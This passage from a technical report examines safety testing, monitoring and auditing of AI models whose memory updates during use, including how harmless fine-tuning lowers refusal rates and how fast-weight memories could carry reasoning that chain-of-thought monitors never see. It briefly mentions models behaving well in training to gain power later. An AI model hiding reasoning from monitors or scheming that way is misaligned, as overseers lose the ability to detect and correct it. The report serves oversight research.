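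The memory's form matters too. The trick with A can't work on a single matrix, because two matrices that return the same answer to every query are the same matrix, and the same write changes both equally. It can work on a memory with two layers, as Tang and colleagues found when they looked at how scale can shift between two matrices. Two Titans memories with the same weights but different momentum would also answer every query alike, then diverge at the next token.

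The outer loop is another reason to expect fewer surprises. It penalises updates that make the following predictions worse, whereas ordinary training never tests how a model behaves after a further gradient step. But this protection only extends to histories like those in training, and good next-word prediction does not imply safe behaviour. *Test-Time Training Undermines Existing Safety Guardrails* reports that updates during use can weaken a model's safety training.

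The theorem is more relevant to designs that rewrite the model's own layers, such as In-Place TTT and TTT-E2E, if the developer tests them with updating switched off. In-Place TTT adds v̂ zᵀ to the matrix W_down, where z is the input to W_down. Making z ten times as large and W_down one-tenth as large doesn't change the model's outputs when updating is off. When updating is on, each update contributes 100 times as much to W_down's output, because both the z in the update and the later input it multiplies are ten times as large. A developer therefore has to test the model with updating on, at the step size and chunk size that users will get.

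Consolidation is closest to the case in the theorem. Google's sleep framework trains new components after release, so no amount of querying the released version can certify what the model will do after that training. The developer could still run many sleep phases before release and test the results, which would provide evidence about typical updates but would not guarantee how the model behaves after every update.

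### What harmless updates have done

The closest practical evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 8,000 ordinary consultations between patients and doctors lowered its refusal rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 87.0% to 57.5%. The model's score on medical questions hardly changed, so a developer who tested only its medical skill would have missed the drop in refusals.

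Other updates on similar material have done much less harm. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared two medical versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The original model gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of high-risk medical queries, one medical version to 61.2%, and the other to 4.8%. The subject of the training texts is therefore a poor predictor of the risk, and the training objective may matter more.

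Some updates appear to improve safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions after each of five passes through the data. On the four datasets with checkable answers, harmful responses generally became more common over the first two passes, then less common. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models gave harmful responses about as often as they had at the start, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gave them less often, and only the smallest model gave them more often on average. Testing only after the first pass would have led to a different conclusion.

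Safety measurements can be misleading. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge model marked many of these useless answers as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that a judge for harmful content and a judge for refusals gave conflicting results on the effect of fine-tuning. A tester who sees a safety score fall after a memory update should read some of the answers before concluding that the model has become dangerous.

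Updates can change a model's general abilities as well as its safety. In their work on in-cell learning, Liu and colleagues wrote new facts into a model in six updates. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text, had fallen by 8.2 points after the first update and by 13.7 points after all six. Scores on three other general tests fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

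Screening what goes into the memory would not fully solve this. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that toxicity filters can catch openly harmful training examples but not harmless ones that still weaken safety. It cites earlier work in which as few as 100 harmless examples did serious damage.

All this evidence comes from ordinary training steps on models that no outer loop had prepared for them, so it does not give a failure rate for Titans or DeltaNet. It does show that harmless text can have a harmful effect on a model that learns from it.

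### Testing after long and varied histories

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, developed a test that would suit neural memories, although the agents they studied stored text. One simulated agent worked in a medical practice and another in a university registrar's office, each with about 4,000 harmless interactions. The test works as follows:

1. Build the memory from the first n interactions.
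2. Ask a fixed set of 40 questions without letting the agent store them.
3. Ask the same questions with no memory at all.
4. Count the cases in which only the agent with memory gave an unsafe answer, and the unsafe content came from the memory.
5. Repeat the process every 200 interactions.

The fixed questions matter because the agent's environment can change along with its memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on an Enron mailbox from the period before the company's collapse. Violations accumulated with or without memory, partly because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

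When the questions were held fixed, violations caused by memory usually increased as the history grew. In the two simulated offices, memories that searched widely and kept items long reached rates of about 30% to 50%, while a memory limited to recent items mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose questions that had already caused trouble in a pilot, so these are not real-world rates. Violations also increased among agents that worked with a developer's files, in all seven combinations of model and platform, as their memory grew from nothing to 20,000 tokens.

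To apply this test to fast weights such as those in a Titans model, testers would have to save the memory state, including momentum, and ask each question on a separate copy, because the model also writes each question to its memory. For the version without memory, they would use the same model with its memory reset to the trained starting values. MemoryLLM can answer without writing to its pool, but testers would have to run each history several times, because random dropping leaves a different pool each time.

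Shuffling the interactions weakened the trend for some of the text memories but did not remove it, so what the agents had stored mattered more than the order. That may not hold for delta-rule memories, whose final state depends on the order of the items. Testers should therefore try some histories in more than one order. They should also vary the length, subject and language of the histories, and mix several users' texts if users will share a memory.

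Reloading saved states would make such tests practical, because the model needs to read a long history only once. Testers can then start thousands of short scenarios from the saved state. Combining Anthropic's list of about 2,100 scenarios with 100 saved states would give 210,000 tests, and a developer could run a sample of them. Loading a state before an unrelated prompt also tests what would happen every day in a product with lasting memory, when a user returns with a new topic.

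Testers should compare each result with the released model's result, not just with the previous state's. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for driving software that keeps learning after deployment, reports that across 12 series of updates to one planner, performance fell below that of the deployed version and stayed there. A common measure of forgetting showed no change, because it compares a model's final performance on each kind of situation with its performance just after learning to handle that situation. A memory could likewise drift far from its released state even if each saved state is close to the previous one.

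### Checking sensitivity from the inside

White-box access can reveal what queries to a fixed model cannot. Let B be a measure of some behaviour, such as the probability of refusing a given harmful request, and L the loss on a possible update text. One gradient step with rate η changes B by about

−η (∇B · ∇L)

The dot product is large when the update moves the weights in a direction that strongly affects the behaviour. In the two-weight example, with the output as B, it gives a predicted change of 0.02 for weights (1, 1) and 1.00 for weights (10, 0.1), close to the real changes. A tester could calculate the dot product for many harmless texts, then run the actual updates on those with the largest predicted effect on refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* uses a related idea to score how much individual training examples degrade safety.

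For a design whose update is not a plain gradient step, the tester would replace −η∇L with the change that the update rule makes. The formula is reliable only for one small step. After thousands of writes, the directions that matter for a behaviour may have changed, so the tester would have to repeat the calculation at states saved during the run. Bakman and colleagues call for white-box tests of this general kind. A low score would not be a guarantee either, because it covers only the behaviours and texts that the tester included.

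## Whether the memory can carry reasoning that never appears as text

Tests before release don't catch every problem, so developers also read what a model writes while it works. This helps because current models do much of their longer reasoning in words. A memory that changes as the model works could carry intermediate results outside the text, where someone who reads only the text would miss them.

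### Why long reasoning has to be written down

In an ordinary Transformer, information moves up through the layers and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never down. If layer 60 of a 60-layer model computes a result, layer 1 can use it only after the model has written it as a token and read it back in. A calculation with 500 steps, each depending on the one before, may not fit into one pass through the layers, in which case the model has to write down partial results.

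In the recorded talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak recalls that ten years ago researchers expected agents to reason entirely in vectors. Overseers would have seen such an agent's behaviour but not its goals, beliefs or plans. Sheffield and colleagues argue that many of the most worrying tasks, such as behaving well in training to gain power later, require a model to develop a strategy and revise it over many steps. If those steps have to appear as text, a monitor has a chance to catch them. This safeguard is partial, because some harmful acts need little planning and written reasoning can mislead.

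Memory updates can carry information that the text leaves out. Suppose a TTT-E2E model gives "Tom" a probability of 60% and "Ines" 40%, and the next word is "Tom". The gradient of the loss starts from an error for each possible next word. This error is the word's predicted probability, minus 1 if the word is the one that came next, so the errors are −0.4 for "Tom" and 0.4 for "Ines". If the model had given "Tom" 90% and "Ines" 10%, the errors would have been −0.1 and 0.1. The transcript is the same in both cases, but the change to the weights differs. That change also depends on the hidden vectors in the updated layers, so unwritten intermediate results can affect it too.

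### Measuring the longest unreadable path

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this concern. It breaks a model's computation into elementary steps, each of which combines two numbers or applies a simple function to one. Steps that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so the paper counts only the steps in the longest dependent chain. Adding four numbers counts as two steps, because both pairs can be added at once and then their sums combined. Adding n numbers counts as about log₂ n steps.

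The depth of a function is the length of this chain in the shallowest circuit that computes it. A limit on the circuit's size rules out giant lookup tables, which could give any answer in very few steps. The next task is to mark the points where information takes a readable form, such as the tokens of a chain of thought. Then

opaque serial depth = max over readable points u of Depth(f_u)

where f_u is the function that computes u directly from the readable points before it.

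Researchers usually can't find the shallowest circuit, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on opaque depth. For Gemma 3-4B, which has 34 layers, the bound is 6,036 + 10 log₂ T for a text of T tokens, or 6,206 at the maximum of 128,000 tokens. A long chain of thought adds a lot of computation but almost no opaque depth, because every token in it is readable.

Depth matters because parallel computation cannot always replace it. Under conjectures that most complexity theorists accept, shallow circuits cannot solve some problems that a step-by-step program solves in reasonable time. One such problem is a standard form of planning, in which each decision changes the options for later ones.

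A persistent memory of hidden vectors removes the bound. The model can read an item, work on it, store the result and repeat this later, so the depth of computation behind a stored item no longer depends only on the model's width and the number of layers and tokens. Counting the writes would give a new bound, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it to be too high to be reassuring.

### What counts as readable

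The result depends heavily on which points someone marks as readable. To decide whether a point is readable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone, or asking whether training pushed the information there to resemble human writing.

Sheffield and colleagues developed the second idea into a rule that a developer can apply before training. They call their measure NLS depth, and it treats an output as readable if it meets these conditions:

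- Pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, which can include code or images as well as prose.
- The model can still produce only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few markers with an obvious function.
- Developers have not altered the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its hidden vectors.
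- Training does not send gradients back through the output from later computation.

The rule classes tokens as readable based on where they came from, so a chain of thought still counts as readable if reinforcement learning turns it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this so that the measure needs only the architecture, the training recipe and the way the model will run. As a result, a low score doesn't guarantee that a model's written reasoning makes sense.

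A Titans network and a MemoryLLM pool both fail the first condition. A successful decoder would not change this, even if it made the memory easier to oversee.

The two papers' figures are not directly comparable. Sheffield and colleagues count any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single step, and they find more ways to run steps in parallel. Their bound for Gemma 3-1B is 1,954, compared with 4,490 in the earlier paper.

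### How different memories affect depth

| Design | Effect on NLS depth | Sheffield and colleagues' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notes stored as text | None | The notes are readable |
| Training between runs | None | It is outside the system that does the reasoning |
| Mamba | Moderate increase | A shallow parallel calculation gives the same result |
| DeltaNet | Moderate increase | The same, with somewhat more steps |
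| Stored hidden vectors that the model reads later | Substantial increase | Each item can build on earlier unreadable ones |
| Gradient steps during a run | Substantial increase | The changed weights carry unreadable information forward |
| Gradient steps prepared by an outer loop, as in TTT-E2E | Substantial increase, and more worrying | Training rewards useful unreadable contents |

Mamba and DeltaNet belong here even though both usually update their memory one token at a time, because the measure uses the shallowest calculation that gives the same result. A memory that only fades and adds is a weighted sum of all its writes, so the writes can be combined in pairs, then in pairs of pairs. For 128,000 tokens this takes 17 rounds instead of 128,000 steps. The delta rule allows the same pairing, because two successive writes amount to one multiplication of the old memory and one addition.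 Each round takes more steps with the delta rule, because it multiplies matrices.

This shortcut requires the update to be linear in the memory. When the memory is a network with two or more layers, as in many versions of Titans, each gradient depends nonlinearly on the current weights, and the updates generally can't be paired in a similar way. Titans may therefore belong with the gradient-based designs, even though it resembles DeltaNet in other respects.

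Kimi K3, whose KDA layers extend the delta rule, has more depth per layer than ordinary Transformers do. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, but probably less concerning than the same depth would be if it came from extra layers.

The depth measure leaves out training between runs because all training sends information from the end of a network back to its earlier layers, so counting it would give every model enormous depth. The measure would probably also leave out consolidation between sessions, unless it happened so often that it became part of the model's reasoning. Leaving them out is a judgement about where the system ends, since the information can be just as unreadable either way.

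For gradient steps during a run, they argue that someone could in principle choose weights so that backpropagation carried everything in the last layer back to the first in usable form. It is hard to show in advance that a particular design will never do something similar.

They worry less about dynamic evaluation, which takes ordinary gradient steps on a text with no outer loop to prepare the model for them. Training never sends gradients through those updates, so it does not directly teach the model to store information it can use later. They would consider a definition that exempted dynamic evaluation, but they would not exempt TTT-E2E, because its outer loop sends gradients through many successive updates.

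### Following a result from layer to layer

How deep the path can get depends on which layers can read what the model has written to memory. In most key-value-binding designs, each layer has its own memory. Cai and colleagues proved that a write to such a memory can influence only that layer and the layers above it when the model processes later text.

A path through private memories can move forward in time or up through the layers, but it can climb the stack only once. Over 100 updates in a 60-layer model, it passes through 60 layers and up to 100 updates of a small memory network. Sheffield and colleagues write that the other outer-loop designs they examined also pass unreadable state back to early layers, but this cannot be true of designs with strictly private memories.

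TTT-E2E does open a downward route. Suppose the model has 60 layers and updates the last 15. An intermediate result at layer 60 affects the prediction, and the prediction's error affects the gradient for every updated layer down to layer 46. The next batch of tokens runs through the new weights at layer 46, so computation can continue from there to layer 60 and go round again. The first pass contributes 60 layers and each later one adds 15. After 100 updates, or about 100,000 tokens, the path is

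60 + 100 × 15 = 1,560 layers

An ordinary Transformer of the same size has 60. Counting the backward passes as well brings the total to about 3,000.

When layers share a memory, later layers can pass information to earlier ones, even if every loss is local. In Universal TTT, a late layer can write to the shared memory at the end of one chunk, and the first layer can read it in the next. In a 60-layer model, each update can therefore add all 60 layers to the path, though the chunks are longer. The table below compares the designs for a hypothetical model of that size processing 100,000 tokens. The last row is for latent reasoning, in which the model feeds its final hidden vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word, as in Meta's Coconut.

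| Design | Updates | Longest path, counting forward passes only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 0 | 60 layers |
| Private memory in each layer, updated every 1,000 tokens | 100 | 60 layers and 100 small memory updates |
| Pool like MemoryLLM's, updated every 512 tokens | 195 | 255 layers |
| TTT-E2E, last 15 layers | 100 | 1,560 layers |
| Universal TTT, updated every 4,096 tokens | 24 | 1,500 layers |
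| Latent reasoning at every token | 100,000 | 6,000,000 layers |

Each write to MemoryLLM's pool can lengthen the path of computation by one layer, because each layer stores its own output and processes it again at the next write. Random dropping does not break this chain, since each write starts from the vectors that the previous write added. After the 650,000 updates in MemoryLLM's endurance test, the longest path would have passed through about 650,000 layers. The test's questions covered only the latest passage, so answering them did not require such a path.

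### Why the possible depth may overstate the danger

Sheffield and colleagues consider most forms of test-time training much less concerning than Coconut. In the table, latent reasoning gives a path nearly 4,000 times as long as TTT-E2E's. They compare outer-loop designs to latent reasoning that runs only occasionally and for a limited number of steps. They also discuss a looser measure that would ignore unreadable loops running only about once a day or week.

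Even so, 1,560 layers is 26 times the usual depth. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that standard Transformers would get about 22% deeper each year if current trends continued. At that rate, a 26-fold increase would take about 16 years.

How often a model updates is also a design choice. Tandon and colleagues found that updating in batches much longer than 1,000 tokens made predictions significantly worse, while shorter batches made training unstable and used the hardware poorly. Better software could make more frequent updates practical. They also varied how many layers to update in a 24-layer model. Updating one or three layers lost the advantage on long texts that the memory was meant to provide, while updating six worked about as well as updating twelve.

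A long path can also carry very little information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, has unusually high NLS depth because each layer repeatedly rescales a set of just 16 numbers, which adds about 12,200 steps over the whole model. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their measure, since such a small operation could not support dangerous reasoning.

TTT-E2E's path is far wider than that, but it is lossy, as the model's poor needle-in-a-haystack scores indicate. Reasoning over many steps often requires exact intermediate values, and a memory that loses a planted string could easily lose those too. This loss may come from training on ordinary text. Cho and colleagues got accurate recall from fast weights by training for it, and reinforcement learning on long problems might reward a model for preserving partial results.

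### Signs of use in trained models

Cai and colleagues have the most direct evidence that trained models use downward routes. They measured whether what the first layer read from memory late in a text depended on what deeper layers had written earlier. In a 12-layer Universal TTT model, it depended on all 77 of those earlier writes in each of 300 books, but in the version with private memories it depended on none, as their proof requires.

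Removing individual routes showed that some affect the output. In a model that draws an object from new angles, blocking layer 3 from reading what layer 8 had written lowered image quality by 0.69 decibels. Blocking a layer from reading its own writes lowered it by at most 0.06 decibels.

Another experiment by Cai and colleagues bears on Sheffield and colleagues' concern about the outer loop. They trained a second language model with the same forward pass, but stopped gradients from flowing from one layer's reading to another layer's writes. When they switched off memory writing in both models and tested them on 1,024 books, the loss rose by 0.0080 in the normal model and by 0.0011 in the second. Training through the updates had made the normal model depend more on its memory, as Sheffield and colleagues would expect. The effect on prediction was still small, since a rise of 0.0080 lowers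 the probability of the right token by less than 1% of its value.

These experiments show that information moves from late layers to early ones, but not that this movement amounts to reasoning. Wang and Reid came closer to showing reasoning when they read an unstated "Seattle" in Mamba-2's memory state, but that was only one unwritten step, and most of their attempts to change an answer by editing such a step failed.

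Tandon and colleagues also tested updating a model on its own writing. They gave each model 8,000 tokens of a book and had it write 8,000 more. TTT-E2E's continuations were easier for a separate Qwen model to predict than those from full attention, and about 20 samples looked reasonable to the researchers. None of these models had been trained to follow instructions or solve long problems, so the test provides little evidence about hidden reasoning in a model that has.

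GPT-6 Astra provides little evidence about whether a self-updating memory can carry reasoning that never appears as text, because such a memory passes extra hidden state from one token to the next and Astra may not. Sheffield and colleagues report that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models, for unclear reasons. Some reports describe Astra as a looped Transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each token. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* points out that such loops need not pass any extra hidden state between tokens.

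A direct experiment would give the model increasingly long calculations that it cannot finish in one pass. The model would write only fixed filler text, long enough to trigger several memory updates, and then give the answer. Researchers would repeat the test with the memory reset after every update. If the model solved the longer calculations only with its memory intact, it would be using the memory for unwritten steps. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might lack practice at working this way or might not try. Sheffield and colleagues raise the same difficulty about measuring what models can do without written reasoning.

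Researchers could also adapt a test that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe for written reasoning. A tester rewords the chain of thought without changing its meaning and checks whether the model does worse. If it does, the model may have relied on something a reader would not see. For a model with fast weights, the tester would have to run the test twice, once with the original memory state and once with a state rebuilt from the reworded text. If performance dropped only with the rebuilt state, the original state probably held something that the meaning of the text did not supply.

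Outsiders can't run such tests on unreleased models without the developers' help. Redwood Research proposes that companies give independent experts unredacted results on how a model's architecture affects the monitoring of its written reasoning. The experts would also run their own experiments, and their reviews would include internal prototypes close to the frontier. They would publish findings regularly, for example every six months.

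## Whether updates can be logged, bounded, undone and re-examined

Tests before release miss some memory states, and monitors that read the model's text can miss information stored in the memory. An operator can still log the updates, limit their size, undo them and retest the model. How well each safeguard works depends on the form of the memory and how many people share it.

### Rebuilding a state from its log

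The starting state, the update rule and the inputs determine a memory state, so an operator who keeps all three can recompute a past state instead of storing it. The log of inputs is usually much smaller than the state. A million tokens at 4 bytes each take 4 megabytes, while a state of a billion 16-bit numbers takes 2 gigabytes. But the log grows with each input, while the state's size is fixed. The table gives the point at which the two are the same size, assuming 16 bits per number in the state.

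| Memory | Numbers in the state | Size of one copy | Tokens whose log takes the same space |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 128-by-128 matrix, as in a KDA head | 16,384 | 33 kilobytes | 8,192 |
| Rewritten weights of the 760-million-parameter TTT-E2E model | 88 million | 176 megabytes | 44 million |
| MemoryLLM's pool | 1 billion | 2 gigabytes | 500 million |
| M+'s long-term store | 20 billion | 40 gigabytes | 10 billion |

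MemoryLLM's endurance test consisted of 650,000 updates of 512 tokens each, or about 333 million tokens. A full log of them would take 1.3 gigabytes, less than one copy of the pool. Replaying the log could take days, since the test itself ran for three. Saving the pool every 10 million tokens would limit the longest replay to 10 million tokens and would use about 66 gigabytes for the whole test.

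The log has to include everything that affects a write:

- the exact model version, and any software setting that acts as part of the update rule, such as the chunk size in Titans
- every token the memory read, including the model's own output if the memory learns from it, as in TTT-E2E
- the order in which different users' texts arrived, if they share a memory
- every reset, and the result of every random choice.

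Logging random choices takes almost no space if the software generates them from a starting number, or seed, and logs only the seed. Logging the choices themselves takes more. A MemoryLLM update drops 256 vectors in each of 32 layers, so a list of the dropped vectors, at 2 bytes per entry, takes 16 kilobytes, eight times as much as the text that caused the update.

### Why a replay can come out differently

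Even a complete log may not reproduce a state exactly, because computers round their results and the order of additions can therefore change a sum. In 16-bit arithmetic, the numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 come in steps of 2. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. AI chips split long sums into parts, and the order in which they combine the parts can depend on the chip, the software version and how many other requests are running.

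In a linear memory with a decay gate that keeps 99.9% of the contents at each token, old rounding errors fade. Their total never exceeds 1,000 times the largest single-step error, as long as the layer receives the same inputs in both runs. (In a deep model, the inputs also differ slightly because of rounding errors in the layers below.) Without decay, errors in a linear memory can keep adding up. In a network memory, a small difference can also grow, because each gradient depends nonlinearly on the current weights.

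Rounding differences between two runs matter more when the model has to choose between discrete options. M+ retrieves the stored vectors that best match a query, and when two vectors are nearly tied, rounding can change which one it retrieves. From then on, the runs differ by much more than a rounding error.

Operators can avoid most of this by using software that always adds in the same order, though it usually runs somewhat slower. They can also save a checksum of the state at intervals, so that anyone replaying the log can check whether the result matches. If it doesn't, a saved copy of the state is better evidence than the replay.

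### Keeping logs and deleting personal data

The log is also a lasting copy of what people wrote. EU data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many cases. If an operator deletes someone's text from the log, nobody can rebuild the later memory states, and the memory may still hold traces of the text.

When each user has a separate memory, the operator can delete the log, the state and all saved copies together. With a shared memory, the order of the steps matters:

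1. Load the last copy of the state saved before the person's text arrived.
2. Replay the rest of the log without that text.
3. Put the new state into use.
4. Delete the text and the old copies.

The shortened log then reproduces the new state, so later replays still work. But the log still contains the model's replies to other users, which may repeat some of what the person wrote. Investigators also lose the old state that produced a disputed answer.

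The EU's AI Act leaves this conflict largely to data protection law. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the current wording. Under Articles 12 and 19, systems in high-risk uses must automatically record certain events, including any that help identify a risk or a major change to the system. Providers must keep these logs for at least six months unless other law, particularly on personal data, provides otherwise. For most uses the Act does not require a full transcript, so a provider could probably comply with a log that has too little detail to replay.

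### Writing inside the rounding gaps

In-cell learning keeps each update small enough that rounding the weights recovers the released file. Developers often release models compressed to 4 bits per weight, which means each weight is stored as one of 16 codes. A block of weights (often 64) shares a scale that turns the codes into numbers. Suppose neighbouring codes stand for 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Compression then turns every original weight between 0.25 and 0.35 into 0.3. Liu and colleagues store what the model learns by moving the weight within this interval, which they call its "cell". If learning moves the weight to 0.32, rounding it still gives 0.3.

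Their formula for the weight in use can't reach the edge of the cell:

w = ŵ + m · tanh(s · u)

Here ŵ is the released value, m is the distance to the nearer edge less a small safety margin, s is a fixed number, and u is the part that training adjusts. In the example, the cell is 0.1 wide and the safety margin is 1% of that on each side, so m is 0.049. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, w stays between 0.251 and 0.349 whatever happens in training. The values of u for a whole matrix come from multiplying two thin matrices, so an update for a model of 27 to 31 billion parameters fits in a separate file of 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes.

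This method wrote 83–99% of 291 real facts into ten compressed versions of Qwen and Gemma models. Most of the facts were drug approvals and lottery draws. Lottery draws make a good test because no combination of numbers is more plausible than another. One 1.7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 1.6% of 507 questions before the update and 95.7% afterwards, including all 99 about lottery draws.

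Liu and colleagues also gave an 8-billion-parameter model six updates in a row, in two separate runs. After every update, rounding returned the stored code for all 6.9 billion weights that the guarantee covers. Twice in each run, however, they recompressed the updated model to make room for more learning, and at this size that changed about a third of the codes each time. After the first recompression, the rounded codes can match only those in the newest file, though Liu and colleagues describe them as the vendor's throughout. An operator who wants the vendor's original back needs to have kept a copy.

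The guarantee also depends on how the software stores numbers. When the 8-billion-parameter model's released values were stored in 16-bit form, 37,443 weights rounded to the wrong code after one update, compared with none in 32-bit form. All the failures were in blocks whose scales were so small that 16-bit numbers were too coarse for the cells, and freezing the 272,192 weights in such blocks solved the problem. In a smaller model, one weight out of 1.4 billion still left its cell at the sixth update in each of two runs without fresh compression. Operators therefore have to check every update, which only requires rounding all the weights and comparing codes.

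### What a limit on the weights leaves open

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that test results for the released model cannot be assumed to hold for the updated one. This caveat matters more than the recovery result to anyone relying on an audit.

Writing new facts caused most of the model's drop in benchmark scores over the six updates, such as the 13.7-point drop on HellaSwag. Recompressing the model lowered scores by only about 0.8 points on average across four tests.

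Whether an operator notices the damage also depends on the test. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model learned the 291 facts, its perplexity rose only from 11.7 to 11.9 on Wikipedia text, but from 28.7 to 48.3 on LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels. Training had mixed in Wikipedia passages to reduce forgetting, so an operator who re-examined the model only on Wikipedia text would have missed most of the damage and approved the update.

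A model can perform very badly even with every weight inside its cell. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter model had already broken down during ordinary training when Liu and colleagues moved all its weights back into their cells. Its perplexity on LAMBADA was then about 2.1 million, compared with 24 for the released model. When training had gone normally, the same step reduced the damage every time. Limiting the weights therefore seems to help when updates are already reasonable, but an update within the limit may still be bad. Even a formula that accounted for each weight's sensitivity underestimated the effect of random changes by a factor of 16 to 383.

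The limit also eventually hinders learning, because each update uses up part of the space in the cells. In comparable runs with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, each update left 78–85% of the space that remained before it, and Liu and colleagues estimate that such a file can absorb about two to three times what it learned in its first task. A check that only looks for escaped weights would keep passing while the model became unable to learn. Fresh compression restores the space, but it didn't fully restore the ability to learn. In the two 8-billion-parameter runs, the share of new facts learned fell from 76% to 38% and from 82% to 45% over the six updates.

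Training on the 291 facts took about 11 minutes, so in-cell learning is currently far too slow for a memory that is updated at every token. Designers could still put a similar limit on ΔW in a fast-weight memory, preferably starting in the outer loop so that the rest of the model learns to work with it.

### Removing one update and keeping the rest

For most fast weights, undoing every update is easy because the software can restore W₀. Removing one write while keeping the later ones is harder. In the delta-rule example, which ended at (4.92, 2.56), the first write had added (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves (1.92, 2.56), which returns 3.2 at the second key instead of 5, because the second write added only the correction needed after the first. Replaying the log without the first item gives (3, 4), which returns 5.

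When updates are simply added, an item can be removed by subtracting its update, as in (6, 4) - (3, 0) = (3, 4). This is exact only for a single layer on its own. In a full model, later keys and values can depend on what the layers below read from their memories, so they could also have been different if the item had never been written. Replaying the log without the item is more reliable, which is another reason to keep the log.

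Neither a reset nor a replay removes copies the model has made elsewhere, such as in a file or an email, and the model may later read them back in.

### Limits that come with a proof

In-cell learning takes its limits from the compression grid, which has only a weak connection to behaviour. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, start from the behaviour they want to preserve. They look for a region T of possible weights around the current ones where

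average violation(θ′) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

The violation could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, with δ as the highest acceptable error rate. If an update would take the weights out of T, the software moves them to the nearest point inside it. The guarantee then holds whatever data produced the update. This would be very valuable for a self-updating memory, because the guarantee would cover histories that no tester had tried.

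The simplest region is a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each weight. The method calculates the range of outputs that the box allows. For example, each weight in the network f(x) = w₂ · w₁ · x, from the discussion of black-box tests, might be allowed to move by up to 0.1. If the weights start at (1, 1), the output at x = 1 stays between 0.81 and 1.21, but if they start at (10, 0.1), it can range from 0 to 2.02. The box therefore keeps the output below a limit of 1.5 for the first model but not for the second, even though both models give the same output for every input before an update.

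For a larger network, the method passes these ranges through every layer, which takes at most four times as much computation as running the model normally. It then searches for the largest box that still meets the requirement. The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The current model already meets the requirement.
- The violation score has a known minimum and maximum.
- The test examples are independent samples from the kind of input that matters.
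- The network's activation functions are monotonic, meaning that they never reverse direction as their input rises.

The last assumption excludes the activation function used in many current language models, including Llama and Qwen, because that function dips slightly before it rises. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say the assumption can be relaxed.

Because the method uses a limited sample, it needs a safety margin. For scores between 0 and 1, N examples and a failure probability β, the margin is

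√( ln(1/β) / 2N )

With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the margin is 1.5 percentage points. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, the worst model in the box must have an error rate of at most 8.5% on the sample. With 100 examples the margin is 15 points, so a 10% guarantee is impossible. The guarantee also applies only to an average, so a memory that made the model obey one rare phrase could easily satisfy it.

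The main obstacle is depth, because the calculated ranges widen at every layer, often far beyond what the network would really do. In a deep network, the early layers may therefore be allowed almost no change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested a small network on handwritten digits, but with a larger image model they changed only the final layer. In the language experiments, they certified a single linear layer that classified hate speech or sentiment from the fixed output vectors of language models. A fast-weight memory usually has several layers above it, so a useful guarantee about the final answer might allow the memory only very small updates.

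Keeping updates within safe bounds can also limit learning. In the digit tests, a model confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on the next task. Accuracy rose to 73% when Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used some data from that task to decide which weights to leave free. An operator rarely knows what users will enter next, so a general-purpose memory might score closer to 20%.

### When the law requires a new assessment

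When nobody can prove that an update is safe, developers can only test the system again, and regulators have begun to define when retesting is required. Under the AI Act, a system for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants or supporting medical treatment, must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

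Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Article 13 requires the provider to list these changes in the instructions for use.

Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning to design them to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. TTT-E2E has such a loop built in because it takes gradient steps on its own writing. Any memory that stores the model's answers has one too.

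The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed many of these duties. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives these dates:

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Definitions, including substantial modification | February 2, 2025 |
| Articles 12, 13, 15 and 19, for listed uses such as hiring and education | December 2, 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

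The postponement does not list the section that contains Article 43, so that article has formally applied since August 2026. But the requirements that a conformity assessment checks a system against are not yet in force, so for now there is little to assess.

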